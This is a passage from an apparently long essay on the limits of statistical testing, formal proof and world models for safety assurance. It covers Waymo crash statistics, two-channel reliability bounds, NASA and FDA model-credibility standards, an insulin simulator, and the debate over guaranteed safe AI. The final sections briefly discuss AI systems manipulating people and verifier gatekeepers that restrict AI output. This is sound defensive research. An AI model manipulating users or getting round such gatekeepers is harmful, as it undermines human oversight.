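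Salako and Zhao identify cases in which assuming independence still gives conservative results. An emergency system that runs rarely and resets completely between uses comes close to satisfying that assumption.

### A new city or a new version

The bound also treats p as a single fixed number, which is reasonable only if neither the system nor its surroundings change. Waymo notes that its current cities get little snow, so its miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Its main comparison with human drivers also leaves out motorways.

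Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that moves to a second city. Suppose 69 million miles without a death have just made the assessor 95% confident in the car's safety in the first city. The assessor then needs more or less driving in the second city, depending on how sure they were beforehand that the car would be at least as safe there.

| Prior confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
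|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles of driving. With 80% confidence, the second city needs more driving than the first did, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the engineering goal for the first city but has only the comparison between the two cities for the second. A very long failure-free record in the first city can also increase the miles needed in the second, because the most pessimistic explanation is then that the first city is unusually easy.

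The same calculation applies to a new version of the software. Waymo's published comparison combines the miles from all its releases. Waymo says that dividing them by release would leave too little data for each. Combining them is sensible for measuring the effect of the whole service, but the combined result doesn't show how safe the latest release is. Waymo evaluates every new release separately before it enters service.

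Failures make this problem worse because engineers may change the system in response. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that a death would probably lead to a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. The company would then have to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, or start collecting data again.

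### Which events count as failures

A record of 3,000 stops without failure may include failures that nobody noticed. If the team's instruments detect a fraction q of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(qn). If q is one half, 3,000 stops with no detected failure support a limit no lower than one in 500. If the instruments never detect some kind of failure, the record sets no limit on its rate.

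A crash count leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, described 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Passing a stopped bus while children are crossing is clearly dangerous, but it appears in crash statistics only if the car hits someone.

Whether a crash counts can also be a matter of judgement. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into the side of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph, and he later died (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). Engineers who want to know whether the software makes fatal mistakes could reasonably leave this crash out. But Waymo's human benchmarks include crashes regardless of fault, so a comparison with them has to include it. Whoever runs the test should decide in advance which crashes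 count, just as they should with allowances for instrument error.

Crash rates for human drivers need the same care. Waymo cites an official estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it adjusts its human benchmark for that, but companies must report even minor scrapes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports before comparing crash rates, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The unit matters too. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

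Some developers count a more frequent event, such as a disengagement, in which a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues find this useful for planning tests but warn against using the trend as evidence of safety. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and fail to take over when they should, so disengagements would fall partly because the drivers were less alert.

### Logs that leave out the type of failure

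Even a log that records every failure may leave out details that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when a log gives the number of failures but not their type. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

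Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the total number of failures. Each assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. Each also sets a minimum failure probability, either for both types together or for each type separately. For each of the four combinations, Salako and Muhammad proved a theorem that gives the lowest confidence the evidence can justify.

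Without any failures, all four theorems require the same number of good decisions, because there are no failure types to record. After a single failure, their results differ greatly. The table shows how many more good decisions it takes to restore the assessor's earlier confidence if the failure came after about 900 billion good ones.

| Failure type in the log? | Minimum failure probability | Further good decisions needed |
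|---|---|---|
| No | Either kind | About 10 billion |
| Yes | For each type separately | About 10 trillion |
| Yes | Only for both types together | No number is enough |

More detailed data leaves the assessor less confident, which seems odd. In the last row, the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor's rare failures are all missed dangers and never false alarms. Under that belief, one false alarm proves that the monitor isn't a good one, and no later success can change that. An assessor who knows only that "one failure" occurred can't draw this conclusion and so regains confidence much too easily.

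The last row depends on a belief that few engineers would hold, so the thousandfold gap between the other two rows is more informative. That gap still depends on the minimum chosen for each failure type, which Salako and Muhammad set at 10⁻¹⁵ in their example. When the failure types are unknown, they recommend calculating the result for every possible split and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

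The scenarios are hypothetical, the sample log is synthetic, and the monitor's failures are not converted into crashes. The work shows that a method designed to be conservative can give an optimistic answer if the data omit something relevant, but not how often this happens in real fleets.

Salako and Muhammad also assume that someone can label each decision correctly. When the monitor intervenes and no crash follows, the intervention may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and the label is only as reliable as the simulation.

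### A record of correct predictions

The team can learn more from the same stops by comparing each measured distance with the world model's prediction. If the vehicle brakes fully from 20 m/s and stops after 44 m, it avoids an obstacle at 45 m, and a team that recorded only crashes would count the stop as a success. But the distance exceeds the model's limit of 43.3 m, so a team that checks predictions can find the model's error before anyone gets hurt.

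The converse happened with the obstacle that came into view only 30 m ahead, where the vehicle crashed exactly as the model predicted.

As with vehicles, after n independent runs in which the model was right, the 95% upper limit on the chance that it is wrong in the next run is about 3/n. The proof excludes a crash whenever the model is right, so the same limit applies to crashes. Three thousand correct predictions therefore support a crash rate of at most one in 1,000, as 3,000 crash-free stops do. Only runs that test an assumption count as evidence for it. If 30 of the 3,000 stops used full braking, the upper limit on how often the brakes fall short in such stops is about 10%.

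Engineers can reuse a record of predictions after a design changes, which is its advantage over a crash record. If they change the vehicle to react at 44 m instead of 45 m, the old crash record is weak evidence about the new design, because stops of between 44 and 45 m were safe in the old design but not in the new one. The evidence for the 43.3 m limit still applies if the vehicle brakes in the same way and under the same conditions, and a new proof can use it.

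A model also lets engineers test its assumptions separately. A test bench can apply the brakes every ten seconds and check that they respond within 0.5 s. In about a year it completes three million trials. With no late responses, that is enough to support a limit of one in a million, if the trials are independent and the bench reproduces conditions on the road. A test vehicle making one stop a minute would need almost six years. The assumption about deceleration needs its own tests, and the sum of the two limits is the limit on the chance that either assumption fails.

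Predictions can be easier to check than a safety monitor's decisions. The braking model predicts the result of the action the vehicle actually took, and the team can measure that result. Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier study in which Farid and colleagues compared the predicted movements of other road users with their actual movements, without having to imagine a different course of events.

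Waymo already relies on predictions where it has driven too few miles to provide direct evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results address deaths directly, but they are only as reliable as the simulator is for crashes of this kind. Engineers could test the simulator against recordings of the roughly 180 crashes with injuries that Waymo's cars had been in by June 2026.

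## Deciding whether a model may carry a high-stakes guarantee

A proof can give a far smaller probability of failure than any test record can support. Engineers might prove, for example, that a system's risk of disaster is one in a billion. Whether they should rely on that figure depends mostly on how likely the model behind the proof is to be wrong.

### The risk that the argument is flawed

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full risk is

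P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety proof provides only P(X | A). Suppose that this is 10⁻⁹, that the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, and that a wrong model leads to disaster 1% of the time. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof hardly helps. Lowering the proved risk to 10⁻¹² would reduce the total by about 0.01%, whereas halving the chance of a wrong model would halve it. For the braking vehicle, the proof rules out a crash completely, so the first term is zero and the second contains all the risk.

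The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. Adding 10⁻⁵ to a risk of 10% makes no important difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create a disastrous black hole, a figure the 2017 paper treats with suspicion. If the argument had a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw had a one-in-a-billion chance of meaning disaster, the risk from a flaw alone would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

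### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory has to be adequate, the model has to be an adequate application of it, and the calculation has to be correct:

P(A) = P(theory) · P(model | theory) · P(calculation).

A machine-checked proof mainly improves the last factor, which needs improving. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

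The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that a model can fail even when its designers understand the theory. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted only 0.006% of the papers in a large biomedical database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is weak evidence about any particular braking model, because biomedical papers are a different kind of argument and many errors never lead to a retraction.

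An argument can also be flawed and still reach the right conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk lower, at under 10⁻¹² per year.

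### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can accurately measure the 0.1% or the 1% in the example, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change a decision. They also argue that doubt is more likely to raise the estimated risk than lower it, because when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

An assessor can also use the formula backwards. If the total risk must stay below 10⁻⁹, and a wrong model leads to disaster 1% of the time, the chance of a wrong model must be below one in ten million. A team with a few thousand test runs can't support that claim, and an assessor can see this without a precise estimate.

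Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster would occur had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a value that low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. People have to work with rough judgements when they can't avoid a choice.

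These replies justify asking for more evidence, but they don't establish how large the risk is. Someone who thinks a flawed argument leads to disaster once in a million cases will calculate a very different total risk from someone who thinks it does in 1% of cases, and the formula gives no way to tell which of them is right.

A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, but it is hard to show that they don't share a mistake. The LHC's black-hole analysis used this strategy. Theory predicts that any black hole the collider made would evaporate. If such black holes didn't evaporate and could consume the Earth quickly, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Verifying a design against several candidate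 models also helps, provided that at least one of them is right.

### A proof as evidence of perfection

Reliability engineers face the same difficulty when they build backup systems. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

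Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such systems can underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the two fail independently on hard demands, they fail together once in 10,000 demands.

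Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by estimating something else for the simple system. They call a system, or channel, "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is *not* perfect. The argument has three steps:

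1. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because either channel alone can make the system safe.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard demand can make A more likely to fail, but it can't make B less perfect.

If p_A and p_B are known, it follows that

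P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for p_A, and a formal proof can support the one for p_B. But Littlewood and Rushby stress that a valid proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. For a physical system, the world model may be wrong too. When choosing p_B, an assessor has to allow for both, as well as for possible errors in the verification tools and any parts the proof leaves out.

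This partly answers the complaint that nobody can estimate the chance of a flawed proof. That chance can be understood as a frequency, the share of imperfect channels among all those that similar teams might have built and checked for the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. Even one in 100 looks ambitious for anything but a very simple component, given that Fonseca's team found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs.

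### When both channels share a mistake

The product formula assumes that p_A and p_B are known, whereas an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should also trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes common to both channels and assume that such a mistake always makes the system fail. The bound becomes approximately

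C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With the figures above, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. British assessors often reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, which in effect sets a minimum for C.

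In later work, Littlewood and Povyakalo dropped the assumption that the beliefs are independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the two bounds multiply and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%. This isn't a guarantee of 10⁻⁸, since the failure probability could be much higher if either belief is wrong.

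The braking vehicle could also have two channels: a complex driving program that normally avoids obstacles and a simple emergency brake with a proof. If both rely on a deceleration of 6 m/s², both fail on a road too wet to allow it. C must therefore include the chance of an emergency stop on such a road, and further work on either program won't reduce that chance.

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a system's requirements can make its backup useless. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and whichever one the system rated healthier was in charge. That computer calculated the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but another computer ignored its low-fuel warning unless both control computers had failed. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor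 should check properties tied directly to the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel each engine's tank contains, rather than whether each component meets its own requirements.

### Simpler models as guards

A self-driving car usually builds its picture of the road with machine learning. Engineers can add a guard that checks each planned action, as ModelPlex's controller monitor does. But a guard that uses the same picture will repeat its errors, so it will approve a path through a pedestrian the picture omits.

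In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour guards with simpler models that engineers can check thoroughly. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can work with a radar sensor and the equations of vehicle motion. Its designers can limit it to a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, and collect strong evidence for those. Because the braking model has only two assumptions, it is much easier to validate than a model of everything on the road.

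Because the guard is simple, it may brake hard for something harmless or for an obstacle the main system was already planning to steer around, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about hazards outside its narrow conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing unnecessary interventions by adding a third system between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would eventually detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. An intermediate system with a different learned model might detect a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Engineers can't give strong assurance for this system because it relies on machine learning, but it only has to make emergencies rarer, not guarantee safety.

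The argument for the emergency brake still depends on a model of its own, however simple. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that although diverse systems are generally more reliable, it is hard to show how much the diversity helps in a particular case.

### How regulators set the bar

Regulators ask for more evidence when a decision depends heavily on a model and when a mistake would do more harm, but they rarely ask for the probability that the model is wrong. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) known as V&V 40, sets out this approach for medical devices. It is still current, and a companion standard, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), applies it to a part of a knee implant. In that example, the model identifies the worst-case size for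 fatigue testing, so it guides a physical test instead of replacing one.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on V&V 40. Pathmanathan (2024) of the FDA explained its nine steps in a webinar. Manufacturers first state a specific question about the real world, such as whether a device will resist fatigue under its worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. They then describe the model's role in answering the question and assess the harm a wrong answer could cause. They choose evidence to match both. For a bench test, the choice might be between one sample, several, and enough for a statistical conclusion. Before collecting the evidence, they explain why it would be sufficient, and afterwards they judge whether it was.

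The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility is enough. It covers only models, or parts of hybrid models, that are based on physics or other first principles, so it doesn't apply to a world model that consists entirely of a trained neural network.

Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), engineers use a grid to rate a model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, each from 1 to 5. Influence is highest when the model is the only source of information, and consequence is highest when someone could die or be permanently disabled. If both ratings are 5, the model is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement of the standard. If there is ample data from the real system in its real environment, influence falls to 1, and managers can decide how much of the standard to apply even if lives are at stake.

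The standard also grades the evidence for a model. The table gives its levels for validation, with examples for the braking model.

| Level | What the model's outputs agree with | Example for the braking model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Data from the real system over its full range of use, for all outputs | Stops by this vehicle at every speed, on all the roads it will use |
| 3 | Data from the real system in a representative environment, for key outputs | Stops by this vehicle on a test track that resembles those roads |
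| 2 | Data from a sufficiently similar system, for key outputs | Stops by a similar vehicle |
| 1 | Available reference information, at the level of the basic concept | Published braking figures |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | An untested assumption of 6 m/s² |

NASA gives separate grades for verification, the origin of the data, technical review and the management of the work, and warns against combining the grades. The braking model could get a 4 for verification and a 0 for validation, and an average of 2 would hide the 0. The grades also aren't probabilities, so an assessor can't convert a 3 for validation into the probability that the model is flawed, which Ord's formula requires.

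In a handbook on using its standard, NASA (2026) advises engineers to assess AI models that predict a real system's behaviour much as they would other models, while considering the extra risks. It notes that a surrogate model inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it approximates.

The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). According to Sidley, the draft combines simulation with track and road tests, so a manufacturer shouldn't have to rely on one simulator for all its evidence. A draft guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also covers frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations.

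### A simulator that replaced animal trials

Regulators have already allowed a mathematical model to replace physical trials in medicine. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high, and too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerous drop in glucose.

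The Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test algorithms that calculate insulin doses. Its equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body, and its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Dalla Man and Cobelli (2009) report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* that the full system also simulates glucose sensor errors and insulin pump behaviour, and that it adequately represented the glucose fluctuations observed in people with type 1 diabetes after meals.

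The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. Three months later, the university in Virginia received approval, based entirely on simulated tests, for a human trial. This cut development time from several years to six months, according to UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

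The evidence behind the virtual patients had gaps. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that when the team built the first version, reliable data on how the model's parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The team kept that variation and changed some averages, for example by assuming that people with diabetes produce more glucose. It then adjusted the adult values to create virtual adolescents and children.

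The first version also described hypoglycaemia poorly. Insulin becomes more effective at removing glucose below a certain glucose level, but the original equations left this out. Since meals raise glucose, comparisons after meals were a weak test of the model at low glucose levels. The 2013 version added this effect, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

The team tested the new insulin equation on data from experiments in which researchers lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a simplified model to the readings above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as the team expected, because the simplified model left out the body's defences against low glucose. This was a mild test because the team had predicted only the direction of the error, not its size.

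The FDA's decision was still reasonable for the use it approved. The simulator helped determine which algorithms were ready for human trials, where doctors could watch for problems the model had missed. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, says that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee the same in patients, but that simulations can test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. The simulator runs a full day in under two seconds, so developers can try far more situations than they could with animals.

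A guarantee for unsupervised use at home would need much more. Even in a later commercial version, a patient's sensitivity to insulin was assumed to stay the same throughout the day. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* acknowledges that this assumption can limit what simulations of several meals show. The 2008 version couldn't have supported a proof that an algorithm never causes severe hypoglycaemia, because its equations were least accurate at the low glucose levels where severe hypoglycaemia occurs.

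## Whether a model of an open system can be validated at all

The insulin simulator was good enough to choose algorithms for closely watched human trials. Some critics doubt that evidence could ever justify using a model for much more than that when it describes an *open* system, one exposed to influences the model leaves out. Roads, human bodies and economies are open systems. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, not physical machines, that nobody can show a model of an open system to be true, and that the worst dangers from AI involve people and other living things that nobody can model accurately.

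### Proofs about symbols, machines in the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the alarm didn't believe it, partly because Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) used the case to argue that proving the system's software correct would probably not have prevented the false alarm.

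Smith argues that no step of a correctness proof compares the model with the world. Every model leaves things out, since otherwise it would be too complicated to use. But a machine acts in the real world, including the parts its model omits, so a program with a valid proof can still do harm. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency" between a program and its specification. He didn't think simulation could provide the missing comparison with the world, because a simulator is also built on a model.

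Smith added that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Conformance relations and discrepancy functions now provide parts of one, but they compare a model only with quantities that someone chose to measure. They can therefore miss factors that a system's designers didn't consider, as the designers of the warning system didn't consider the moon.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, went further and claimed that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was impossible even in theory. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a three-step summary of the argument. Fetzer called it reasonable, provided that the first step described his opponents' view:

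1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can do this for an algorithm, which is abstract, but not for a program that runs on a physical machine.
3. Trying to guarantee reliability is therefore fruitless, with little to gain and much to lose.

Three verification researchers, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, rejected the first step. They saw verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions, as physics does. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart was too small to matter, and that anyone who denied this would have to give up physical science too. Barwise, a logician, accepted that no theorem is certain to hold of a machine, but he rejected the third step. He thought applied mathematics can justify beliefs well without making them certain, and that models of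 computers are better than most. He worried more about the people who use computers, and called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

Little of the disagreement was left by 1990. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, Fetzer (1990) restated his thesis as saying that proofs provide only relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing against him, agreed. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing. He prefers Cohn's critique in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, which came out of a project to verify a microprocessor. Paulson describes that critique as aimed at exaggerated claims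 about what people had verified.

Paulson also reports how engineers test seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended. The replies to Fetzer therefore show that verification is worth doing, but they do not refute Smith's premises.

### True, or good enough for a purpose

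In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made a broader argument about numerical models in the earth sciences, such as models of groundwater. They argued that people can show a model is true only if the system is closed, meaning that they know everything that affects the result. Natural systems are open, and their properties are never fully known. A successful prediction doesn't prove a model true either, because a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out, as they did when the braking vehicle's quick reaction made up for a wet road. Observations can therefore *confirm* a model, meaning add to its support, but they can't establish that it is true.

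Oreskes and her co-authors found failed predictions ambiguous too. Suppose someone says they will stay home and write if it rains, but when it rains they go out because of a death in the family. Their statement was incomplete rather than false.

The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has written about climate models, accepts that models are incomplete and partly false, but denies that this settles whether people can rely on them. In her view, testers should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, which a partly false model can be. For example, test stops can support the claim that the braking model predicts stopping distances to within 2 m on dry roads from speeds of up to 20 m/s. NASA's definition of validation fits this view because it refers to a model's intended uses.

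Parker's reply means that even if nobody can show that a model is true, it doesn't follow that nobody can validate it. The system's openness is still a problem, because a claim that the model is adequate also covers future runs in conditions that nobody fully controls. The reply helps least when the model's purpose is very broad. For example, a model adequate for proving that a vehicle never hits anything on any road must allow every stop the vehicle could make on any road, and no set of tests can establish that it does.

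### Bodies, minds and societies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, makes an argument about the dangers that its supporters most want to prevent:

1. A strong guarantee about events in the world requires a precise model of whatever leads to them, and complete data about the starting state.
2. The most serious dangers from AI, such as new viruses and mass deception, work through human bodies, minds and societies.
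3. No such models or data exist for these, and none will soon.
4. AI won't provide them in time, because major help would take an AI system far more capable than human experts.

As evidence for the third premise, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. He contrasts the proposals with the software on the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified properties of that software, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground safely.

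Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks advocates have well-understood, closed domains in mind when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He dismisses the idea that anyone can build models that are both sound and tight enough to prove something useful, though he says he would love a demonstration that he is wrong.

Ammann responds mainly to the first premise, arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. Likewise, a range of possible starting states can replace complete data.

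For viruses, she proposes comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for a simulation of the whole body. But a sound model of *harm* has to include every way a DNA sequence can do harm, and this check would miss one that Dickson mentions, inserting the sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this for a list of pathogens requires no model of the body, but the proof doesn't cover new, unlisted pathogens.

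Another answer is to guarantee safety over short periods, so that nobody has to predict a whole journey. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple one stands by. The verifier only has to show that two steps from now, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. For the braking vehicle at a steady 20 m/s, two steps of 0.1 s cover 4 m, so the driving program may continue as long as the obstacle is at least 4 + 43.3 = 47.3 m away. The design still relies on a model of the brakes, and it needs a safe state to return to, such as a stopped vehicle. There is no comparable state to return to once a virus has spread.

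Dalrymple and colleagues add that the critics' argument would count against every approach to safety. If no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects testing alone to give a stronger guarantee. But Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds can accept it and conclude that nobody should promise guarantees for such specifications.

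The paper also argues that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system carrying out one plan needs good predictions only along that plan and can correct its course as it goes, whereas a verifier needs limits that hold for everything the system might do.

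Dickson's premise about AI has held up poorly for software. *Specula*'s agents already write models of real systems that match the systems' logs and expose real bugs, though the agents are not superhuman in general. For bodies and brains, we also lack measurements, which better modelling alone won't supply.

### How wide a sound model of people has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check a list of possible human behaviours. The list is sound only if it includes everything people might do, and it may then be too long to be useful.

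Pedestrians standing at the kerb, right beside a vehicle's path, sometimes step out, so a sound model has to include the possibility that one will do so at any moment. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle can then be going no faster than 8.4 m/s when the pedestrian is 10 m ahead and no faster than 2.7 m/s at 2 m, and it can never drive past. An engineer can make the model useful by assuming that pedestrians don't step out in front of a close vehicle, but then the model is no longer sound.

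Physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a message from an AI system. If the model allows readers to believe anything and act on it, a verifier will reject almost every message.

Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to work better for electricity grids and supply chains, where individual differences can average out. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, 100,000 of them will boil one, give or take about 300. But households don't always act independently. The end of a popular television programme can make them act at once, and an AI system that talks to all of them could do the same.

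She suggests limiting what AI systems can communicate if they are capable of manipulating people. If a verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, the system can choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, so it can convey at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about 10 bits. Another critic asked how much economically valuable work could be done under such a restriction. The proposal avoids the need for a model of human psychology and may be a sensible precaution, but Dickson's third premise still stands for AI systems that converse freely with people.

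### ARIA's change of course

ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme partly to provide the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wants. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

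The programme has since moved £18 million, set aside for training specialised AI, to its modelling and proof tools. In the interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams applying for the money.

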